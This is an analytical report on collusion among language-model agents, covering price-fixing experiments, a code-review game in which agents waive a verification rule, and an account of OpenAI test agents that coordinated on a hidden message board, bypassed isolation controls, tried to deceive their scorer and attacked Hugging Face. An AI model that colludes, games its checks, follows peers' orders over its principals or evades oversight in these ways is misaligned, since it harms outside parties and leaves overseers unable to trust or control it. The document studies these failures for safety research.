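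Sellers can keep prices high with an agreement, which is explicit collusion, or without one, which is tacit collusion. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to emails between Arena agents. An email counts as explicit collusion if it proposes specific prices, territories or output, as when Claude Opus 4.6 suggested to a rival that both charge \$2.50 for snacks and \$3.00 for water. It counts as tacit if it only signals a wish to coordinate. Under American and European competition law, agreeing to fix prices is an offence even if nobody sticks to the agreement, but a seller that matches a rival's price on its own initiative is competing normally. Tacit collusion is therefore much harder to prosecute, and software agents may be good at it.

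### Sellers that cannot talk

The first experiment of this kind with language models, from the winter of 2023–24, is reported in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). Two GPT-4 agents ran competing firms for 300 rounds. Each agent saw the prices of the last 100 rounds and its own sales and profits, and it could leave notes for itself. It couldn't contact its rival and wasn't told that the rival was software. Its main instruction was to maximise long-run profit.

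The two products differ slightly, so a more expensive seller keeps some of its customers and competition doesn't push the price down to the cost of 1. The competitive price, at which neither seller can gain by changing only its own price, is 1.47. The monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, is 1.92. These figures follow from the study's demand formula, and customers' surplus is measured relative to buying nothing.

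| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit | Customers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 and 1.47 | 22 | 22 | 72 |
| 1.92 and 1.92 | 34 | 34 | 33 |
| 1.65 and 1.92 | 41 | 20 | 47 |

The sellers face a social dilemma like those in the earlier sections, but mutual defection is the best of the three outcomes for their customers.

Fish and colleagues tried two prompts, with 21 runs each. One repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky experiments and pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above 1.47, but prices averaged 1.69 with the second prompt and were substantially higher with the first, sometimes even above the monopoly price. Agents with the first prompt also answered "yes" all 20 times when asked whether a lower price sells more, so the hint about undercutting gave the agents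 no new information. The wording seems to have changed what they paid attention to. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, so two years of progress hadn't removed the tendency.

The agents' notes suggest that they kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Fish and colleagues then reset the simulation to earlier points, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set its price again. This raised the price by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. This is good evidence that an agent's plan to avoid a price war affects its price, but the effect is small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and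 monopoly prices.

Collusion should be harder with more sellers because more rivals might undercut. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested markets of four sellers that couldn't communicate, using each provider's cheapest model with little or no reasoning. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit, markets of Claude Haiku 4.5 sellers reached 79%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72% and DeepSeek 24%, while GPT-5 nano earned no more than the competitive profit. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports a steeper decline as the number of sellers grew. In its markets, the excess over the competitive level fell from 36% with three sellers to 11% with four and 3% with five.

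GPT-5 nano also cooperated least of the 25 models in Affonso's games, but that didn't make it a good competitor. In its markets, prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled, which drove customers away and hurt the sellers as well. Low profits can therefore occur alongside prices that are even worse for customers than a successful cartel's.

In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini did the most to raise prices but gained little from it. It opened with the highest price, and the Claude and DeepSeek sellers priced a few cents below it and earned more. Once the market had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five. This restraint let its rivals exploit it and also hurt customers.

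### Sellers with a private channel

Anthropic ran a Bertrand game in 2026 with three to eight agents. Each paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they started colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches. Dividing up a market this way is also collusion, because the sellers avoid competing with each other.

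When Anthropic then removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. Matching alone is weak evidence, because competing sellers with equal costs should also end up at the same price. How far that price stood above the wholesale cost matters more, but Anthropic doesn't report it. The explicit price floors are much clearer evidence, since sellers who intend to compete have no use for them.

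### Agents that approve each other's work

Collusion can also happen without a market. Companies may have agents check one another's work, and two agents can make their tasks easier by waiving the rules for each other. Shi and colleagues devised a game about this in 2026, and *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) describes and extends it.

In each of a series of episodes, two agents examine different pieces of code and record whether they have a bug. The agents exchange two short messages each and then accept or reject each other's work. An agent is allowed to accept only on the basis of its partner's complete log of tool calls. But these logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, and a message can hold only 200, so an agent that follows the rule has to reject everything. Both agents get 10 points each time one of them accepts correct work or rejects incorrect work. Most work is correct, so the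 reward usually favours accepting, even though the rule forbids it.

Cahyono counts an episode as collusive if both agents accept. Cahyono reports that Shi and colleagues saw collusion in 94% of runs across ten models. Some pairs openly agreed to relax the rule, while in others one agent began relaxing it privately. This collusion is fairly mild, because the rule is impossible to satisfy and the accepted work is usually sound. Still, the agents were allowed to reject, and a principal who relied on the check would wrongly believe that someone had read the logs.

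Cahyono asked what would make such a pair stop. For each of three models, Cahyono saved the histories of 15 pairs that had already colluded twice, then resumed each history several times with one thing changed. The table shows the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 100 | 100 |
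| Reward stops without notice | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Same penalty with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stops and both memories are wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pairs that had never received a reward didn't collude at all, so the reward was needed to start the behaviour but not to keep it going. One Gemini agent wrote that there were "no rewards" any more and that it was "torn", but accepted anyway.

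Replacing one agent stopped the pair from colluding only if the reward had also stopped. In that case the newcomer rejected everything, but the remaining agent kept accepting unverified work, in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. If the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept unverified work too. Collusion returned within five episodes in 13 of 15 Gemini runs, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were new. For GPT-6-Luna it returned in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always colluded, even when both agents were new. When the newcomer was a different model, collusion still returned in 69 of 90 runs.

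Collusion depended on the agents' memories, but the parts that mattered differed between models. Deleting past messages ended collusion for GPT-6-Luna, reduced it to 45% for Gemini and made no difference for DeepSeek. In a small follow-up, Cahyono let GPT-6-Luna agents remember only their last five episodes after the reward stopped. Collusion faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory, even though the agents could still remember colluding without a reward. An operator who replaces one agent or deletes only the messages may therefore fail to stop the collusion.

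The most effective repair was to make the rule possible to follow. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs now fitted through the channel and secretly made one agent's work faulty. GPT-6-Luna accepted its partner's faulty work in 0 of 45 cases, DeepSeek in 0 and Gemini in 2. Agents with wiped memories accepted none. The colluders had learned that a summary was enough when nothing better was available, but they still read full logs and acted on them. The test doesn't show whether they would insist on a log if a partner sent only a summary, as a careful checker would need to.

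These results come from one game and from pairs that had colluded fairly quickly, so they may overstate how persistent collusion is. In a test with only five pairs of GPT-6-Luna agents, which searched databases instead of checking code, collusion fell to 1 of 25 episodes when the agents were told that the reward had stopped.

### Self-interest or concern for the other agent?

Agents that keep prices high together, or pass each other's work, look considerate towards each other. Most of this behaviour has simpler explanations.

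In the checking game, a correct acceptance earns each agent 10 points, so selfish and prosocial agents both have reason to accept. The penalty comes closer to separating the two motives because it cancels the accepting agent's 10 points but leaves its partner's intact. A selfish agent then gains nothing by accepting, while one that cares about its partner may still have reason to. DeepSeek and Gemini still accepted almost every time under the penalty, but they did the same after learning that the reward had stopped for both agents. A learned habit of accepting explains both results.

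Cahyono also looked for signs of loyalty in GPT-6-Luna. An auditor asked each agent whether it had received its partner's complete log, and the partner lost 10 points if the agent honestly said no. The agents never lied in 60 answers, although they had just accepted most of the work without a log. When a partner admitted that its answer might be wrong and asked the agent to accept it as a favour, colluding agents accepted wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases. Neither result suggests that the pairs were protecting each other, though an agent can care about its partner and still refuse to lie for it.

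Self-interest also explains much of the high pricing. In the duopoly of Fish and colleagues, a seller that undercuts the monopoly price earns about 41 instead of 34 for one round. If its rival then returns to the competitive price permanently, the seller that undercut earns 22 instead of 34 in every later round. A selfish seller that expects this retaliation therefore does better by holding the price if it values the next round's profit at about 40% or more of this round's. A seller instructed to maximise long-run profit easily meets that condition.

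Concern for the rival could produce exactly the same price. Suppose neither seller thinks about future rounds, but each gives the other's profit weight w. Their equilibrium price is then

p = 1 + 0.25 / (1 − q(1 + w))

where q is the share of potential customers who buy from each seller at that price. With w = 0 this gives 1.47, and with w = 1 it gives 1.92. GPT-5.2's average of 1.79, at which q is about 0.41, corresponds to a w of about 0.66. The price alone can't tell an observer whether the sellers are selfish and patient or short-sighted and fairly generous to each other.

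Some other evidence favours patience as the explanation for high prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that patient sellers, which gave more weight to future profit, priced above the competitive level, while short-sighted ones didn't. Concern for a rival wouldn't by itself create that pattern. But when Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents that earlier profit was always preferable to later profit, the average price fell only from 1.69 to 1.685, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often. Perhaps the instruction was too vague, or any mention of the future made the agents think about it more.

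A third possibility is that sellers start with high prices and are reluctant to lower them. In a pilot of the same duopoly with GPT-6-Luna, Cahyono found that new sellers opened near the price ceiling in their prompt, above the monopoly price. Pressure from a principal can also keep prices up. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that sellers hesitated to collude when an overseer was present, but that urgent demands from an authority figure outweighed this hesitation.

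To separate these explanations, an experimenter could keep the instruction to maximise profit and change only facts that matter to one kind of seller.

| Change | Selfish sellers that look ahead | Sellers that also care about each other |
|---|---|---|
| The market lasts one round | Price falls to 1.47 | Price stays above 1.47 |
| The rival is a program that never reacts | Seller undercuts it fully | Seller undercuts it less |
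| The rival's profit goes to nobody | No change | Price falls |

Telling sellers to value a rival's profit would be easier, but it would mostly test obedience, as prosocial prompts did in the earlier experiments. Researchers can also test whether sellers care about customers by changing only what the sellers know about them. For example, if sellers learn that their buyers are poor, a selfish seller should keep its price and one that cares about customers should lower it.

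None of these pricing studies runs that comparison. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) replaces the profit goal with a customer-friendly one instead of combining the two. When instructed to minimise prices, a small DeepSeek model lowered them somewhat but kept a healthy margin. Even when instructed to minimise profit, it seemed to treat positive profit as a requirement. This suggests that a model's tendency to preserve profit as a seller doesn't come only from its instructions.

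Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) made the closest attempt in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, changing the model and keeping the pricing prompts. They fine-tuned a "rational" copy of GPT-4o to maximise its own payoff and a "moral" copy to weigh its own payoff against what it would earn if the other player acted the same way. Each copy then played the duopoly against itself, with prompts adapted from Fish and colleagues.

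| Model | Average price, profit-focused prompt | Average price, prompt that mentions undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Rational version | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral version | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The ordinary GPT-4o cooperated far more than people in the researchers' simple games and also charged the most, which is consistent with the idea that cooperative dispositions raise prices. But for concern for the rival to explain those prices, its weight w would have to fall from about 0.77 with the first prompt to 0.13 with the second, just because the wording changed.

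The moral version's behavior is even harder to explain. In the simple games, its apparent dislike of earning more than its partner was about twice as strong as the rational version's, so it should have been more reluctant to undercut. The formula used to train it also favors high prices, since a seller considering what it would earn if both charged the same price would choose 1.92. Yet the moral version charged the least. Lu and colleagues attribute its low prices to a preference for conduct that everyone could adopt, but that argument leads to low prices only if customers' interests count, and the formula includes only the two players. The training may have taught the model something broader than the formula, or the differences may be partly due to chance, since each pairing had only three runs per prompt.

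An experiment that includes customers would need many more runs, because the price difference to detect would be smaller. If two sellers valued each other's profit fully and their customers' surplus half as much, they would charge about 1.77 instead of 1.92 under the demand formula of Fish and colleagues. That difference is half as large as the one Lu and colleagues got from GPT-4o by changing the prompt.

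## An observed case: OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face attack

The pricing and checking experiments each involved a few agents in a setting that researchers had built to study collusion. In July 2026, hundreds of agents colluded in a test unrelated to cooperation. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can use a particular flaw to break into software, intending each agent to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it in about five days. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents bypassed the controls that kept them apart and tried to deceive the program that scored their work.

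OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these as dangerous actions "that no human directed". In its technical report, OpenAI says that the agents obtained credentials and some internal data from Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. The cooperation was collusion both because the test's rules forbade it and because it harmed an outsider. It also worked against the agents' principal, OpenAI, which wanted to know what each agent could do by itself.

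### What the investigators could see

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the agents worked together. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI with access to the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning.

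Nobody could read that much material in six days, so agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on this model, and the rest ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Wijk and colleagues found that the analysis agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. They warn that this may have made the attacking agents look better coordinated and better intentioned than they were. Most of the counts below come from this kind of automated sorting.

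OpenAI could also redact non-public information. It limited the investigators to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning and removed some context about how it had trained the research model. Several explanations of the agents' behaviour depend on that training. Wijk and colleagues say that no other redaction mattered to their conclusions. The investigators also couldn't run new tests on the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

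The agents also lacked safeguards that OpenAI's customers get. When OpenAI later gave models the system prompt and surrounding software from its public products, their tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often this behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

Some of the agents referred to a "swarm" or a "collective" in their reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a dispute over the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calling them several "civilizations". Critics objected that such language drew attention away from OpenAI's responsibility. Rao's *Walter Mitty effects in AI incident* suggests that an agent's words can shape its actions without correctly explaining them. An agent that writes about helping its peers may therefore be more likely to help them,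 even if its words don't describe its original motive.

### How the agents organised themselves

The board began when one agent asked for help with a task it had concluded was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Over the following days, agents mostly used the board to give each other information. Wijk and colleagues counted about 37,000 messages sharing information or ideas and 19,000 containing questions or requests, but only a few explicit trades of favours.

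About ten hours after the board began, an agent with the same task as the board's founder arrived with a much larger computing budget. The founder gave it a file of notes, and the new agent started to divide up the work, complaining of "too many duplicate efforts". It sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. The resulting hierarchy was looser than the sprawling one described in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The new agent sent only about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and only nine of 30 randomly sampled agents ever received work that could be traced back to it.

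The agents also had to settle on conventions, which are useful only if others adopt them, as in the earlier file-format game. The first agent to create a personal mailbox announced it to everyone but never received a message in it. About five hours later, another agent independently came up with the same idea, which isn't surprising since nearly all the agents ran on one model. Later still, an agent inspected a newly created mailbox and copied the idea within minutes. Its own mailbox eventually held 124 entries.

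Agents named an "owner" for a shared resource and posted messages such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with one another. In one team, only the owner was supposed to write to a shared file. When the file disappeared and the owner didn't answer, a teammate looked up how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

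Nothing enforced these rules, and agents could follow them without serving their purpose. One agent proposed a high-stakes step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when none did. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite its HOLD. In a message that OpenAI published, an agent complained that a third group had "ignored our pause requests". Agents also spread errors through the board. One inferred from two earlier waves of computer restarts that another was coming and persuaded others to speed up their plans, but the restarts didn't come when it predicted.

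On July 13, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action that nobody had intended. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, which lets readers check that a message comes from whoever published a particular key earlier. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published keys, and the board held 429 signed messages. A valid signature doesn't show that the sender has any right to give orders, however. At least one agent also acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

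Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. The group was also looking for a general way to pass the test, but they never saw it find one, and they couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on July 12 for reasons the investigators don't know, so the incident doesn't show what the group would have achieved with more time.

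### Why so many agents joined

When the attack on Hugging Face began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours. More than 90% of them quickly joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly. An analysis agent looked for the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have several reasons.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents (of 100) |
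|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to its task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure that agents could share | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| A chance to reset the software it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group or returning favours | 21 |

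The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail, but the pattern suggests that generosity was not the main reason for joining. Almost every agent was looking for information that would help with its own task. If one agent found a general way to satisfy the scorer, all of them could use it, so their interests mostly coincided.

A selfish agent in that position would still have preferred that others do the work. Information on a message board is like the pot in a public goods game, except that one agent can use it without leaving less for the next. Agents could have worked only on their own problems and waited for others' results, but Wijk and colleagues didn't notice this kind of free-riding. Agents did prefer work that would also help with their own task, and a few did only such work. Many others took up an open part of a project without much thought about whether it would benefit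 them.

Conformity also played a part. One agent recognised that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes an agent that had paused because it shouldn't do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent wrote GO on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The paused agent treated this as authorisation and carried on, although a peer had no authority to give it.

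Some agents refused. One saw what the others were doing, called it "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Others took steps to stop the transfer of private data. But when Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts, they found only three to six agents that had considered alerting humans, and none that had tried. Some thought reporting wasn't their task or saw no easy way to do it. Others posted their concerns on the message board, which had no more authority over them than any single peer.

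The 90% figure also describes a selected group. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents ever used the board, and most of these had gone looking for a way to cheat after getting stuck. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Agents with solvable tasks might have responded differently to the same invitation.

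### Agents that gave up their own runs

An agent could benefit from joining the attack, but not from running some of the group's experiments. To learn how the scorer worked, the group needed agents to try things that might crash their computer or make their own task impossible. The main coordinator often appointed a "recruiter" to find agents with little computing budget left and persuade them to volunteer.

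Volunteers faced real danger. One announced an experiment to the board and never reported back. Its transcript ends right after the attempt. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the experiment. Wijk and colleagues describe four other cases in enough detail to compare what each agent thought it was risking.

| What the agent thought of its own chances | What happened around it | Its decision |
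|---|---|---|
| Already lost | Another agent approved the experiment if it would accept "permadeath" | Went ahead |
| Badly damaged | A recruiter held it to an earlier promise | Tried to delay, then agreed |
| Perhaps "already near zero", but with a very large budget left | Others urged it to sacrifice its run at once | Agreed |
| Very good | It had first proposed this kind of experiment itself | Withdrew |

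The agent in the second row had promised to take part, then asked for a two-hour delay. A recruiter replied that the agent had no score left to lose and that the result would save "hundreds", adding "please honor commit". The agent had a "gut" feeling that it shouldn't throw away its remaining budget, but it decided that "continuity and fairness" favoured going ahead. The investigators couldn't confirm that it went ahead, and they don't know how the experiment in the third row ended.

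The last agent had encouraged others to run such experiments, and several did. When its own turn came, it was more than 90% confident that it already had a valid answer. It estimated that a riskier version of the experiment would be useful in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its run in more than 20%, so it removed its preparations minutes before submitting.

These decisions fit the earlier formula for concern about others. Suppose an experiment would destroy an agent's own chance s of passing and would raise the chance of each of N peers by d. An agent with weight w on each peer's success should volunteer if

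w × N × d ≥ s

For example, if the result would raise 300 peers' chances of passing by one percentage point each, the group can expect three extra passes. An agent that gives itself a 2% chance then needs a w of only about 0.007 to sacrifice that chance, while one that gives itself a 90% chance needs 0.3. A sacrifice by an agent that seems to have almost no chance therefore reveals little about how much it cares about its peers. A sacrifice by an agent with good prospects would be stronger evidence, but none of these four agents made one.

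Smaller acts of help are harder to explain by self-interest. Some agents set up background programs to post information to the board after they had submitted their work. They expected OpenAI to have shut them down by then, so hope of being repaid can't explain the help. One reasoned that the information was "not useful to us, but shared pool. Still add." Setting up the program could also spoil the agent's own submission.

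Many of the agents had obtained their answer in a forbidden way and believed that the scorer would check for this and fail them. OpenAI's version of the test did not check, so they could have passed at any time by submitting the answer. The recruiter who said there was no score left to lose was wrong, though apparently sincere. An agent that knew this would have had no reason to run these experiments, and its peers would have had no use for the results. Even this unforced generosity therefore fails the test proposed earlier for manipulated cooperation.

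### Competing explanations

Wijk and colleagues attribute part of the behaviour to a general inclination to help "peers". This description fits agents that shared discoveries with no benefit to themselves, but it doesn't explain where the inclination came from. According to SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned 'collective attacks' via secret 'message board'* (2026), Eric Wallace of OpenAI gave a more practical account at the Black Hat security conference, saying the agents reasoned that helping the group "could save everyone time as a whole".

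OpenAI trains its models to hand parts of a task to a small number of other agents and to exchange information with them through a collaboration tool. It believes that this habit spread to situations in which it hadn't provided the tool. In May, during training, one agent left a note in a shared system asking whether anybody had a missing file, and others later found such notes and answered them. Training then reinforced the behaviour. Over one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

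This is the best-supported account of why the agents looked for one another. It also helps explain how quickly they rebuilt the board in July after OpenAI had unknowingly wiped an earlier one, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*. Whether it explains the sacrifices is less clear. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers whether agents' willingness to give up their own score could carry over to other settings. One commenter objects that companies typically reward each model for its own answer. Such training would teach agents to accept help, but not to give up their own chance of success. A shared team reward could teach them to do both, but the independent investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

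Training as a subagent might also teach deference. A subagent takes its task from an orchestrating agent and has little reason to ask whether that agent is entitled to assign it. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that OpenAI thinks this training was important in making agents defer to others. The agent that accepted a stranger's GO fits this explanation well, as does one that reasoned, "We should obey collective." But agents also ignored requests to pause, vetoed one another's plans and delayed promised sacrifices. Only a quarter of the sampled agents cited an assignment or a division of labour as a reason for joining the attack.

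Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University, offers three hypotheses in i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026). The first is training that rewards a group's shared objective. The second is sycophancy, since a model trained to be agreeable may give in when its peers keep pressing it. Sycophancy could explain the agents that gave in to recruiters, but not those that left information behind without being asked. The third is the human writing in the training data, which is full of examples of solidarity and self-sacrifice. This last hypothesis is plausible but hard to test, because nearly every language model was trained on similar writing.

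The agents may also have cooperated because they were mostly copies of one model and expected one another to reason alike. *Liquid intelligence*, another LessWrong post, disputes this, citing public goods games that its author reran with GPT Sol. However, Sol powered only about one in twenty of the attacking agents, and the research model may have treated its copies differently.

The agents seem to have made sacrifices more because they had little to lose than because they were especially loyal. This explains which agents the recruiters targeted, what arguments they used and why one agent withdrew. But a selfish agent with nothing to lose would be indifferent, so some other disposition must have led them to make the sacrifices. It could have been concern for peers, deference or a trained habit of collaboration, which are hard to distinguish using the transcripts.

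An experiment could test whether agents volunteer out of concern for peers, deference, or sycophancy. Researchers could give GPT-5.6 Sol a similar message board with harmless tasks and vary whether an agent believes it can still pass, whether anyone asks it to volunteer, and whether the result would help other agents or only satisfy whoever asked. Agents concerned for their peers should volunteer less when the result would help nobody. Deferential agents should respond more to who is asking than to the benefits of the request. Sycophantic agents should give in more often the longer others press them.

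Similar behaviour has appeared in other tests and in another developer's agents. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, describes a second case in which OpenAI agents exchanged thousands of messages over weeks to collaborate on a web research test. According to Anderson, the UK AI Security Institute saw instances of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 use public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably uses similar subagent training but notes that this is unconfirmed.

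The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. OpenAI is building training exercises that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. The exercises should help with messages such as GO, but they wouldn't have stopped an agent that joined to get information for itself. OpenAI also plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. That may prevent more trouble, since agents that stop when they get stuck have little reason to look for a message board.

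### Whether safe agents make a safe group

Anderson concludes from the incident that safety often doesn't carry over from individual agents to groups. A group can lack a good property that all its members have, or have a dangerous ability that none of them has. In 2025, for example, hackers split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents, so each agent could behave acceptably while the whole operation did damage. Anderson also cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, who show that agents can each be open to human correction yet resist it as a group.

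A larger group of agents is more likely to find and share a harmful shortcut. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding one and posting it to a shared board. If these chances are independent, there is about a 70% chance that at least one agent posts the shortcut, and then every agent on the board has it. A test of a single agent would miss the danger 999 times out of 1,000.

By the same calculation, making each agent safer still helps the group. If safeguards cut each agent's chance a hundredfold, as OpenAI's production software could do for the chance of compromising infrastructure, the group's probability falls from about 70% to just over 1%. But the calculation assumes that agents fail independently, and Anderson argues that copies of a model are likely to fail together when they meet the same misleading message or impossible task. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it measured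 the hundredfold reduction with a message board present, so agents influenced by their peers might benefit less.

The Hugging Face attack is also an imperfect example of safe agents forming an unsafe group, because many of the agents were trying to cheat before they met. Anderson acknowledges this and suggests that the other agents' example may have appealed to them because it justified what they were already doing. Anderson also cites a study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the spread of misaligned ideas between agents is currently easy to mitigate. However, Anderson suspects that a simulation may not reproduce the kind of idea that would spread in a real group.

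OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* argues in response that these factors caused one another and that the combination won't stay rare. The evidence from the board mostly supports this argument. Agents with impossible tasks kept searching because they were persistent, their searching led them to the board, and the messages there gave them more things to try.

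A group can also restrain its members. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset for access, but worried that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security). It asked the board for "CONSENT or VETO". Another agent vetoed the plan, and the first one dropped it. Both were using a computer that the group had broken into, and neither objected to that.
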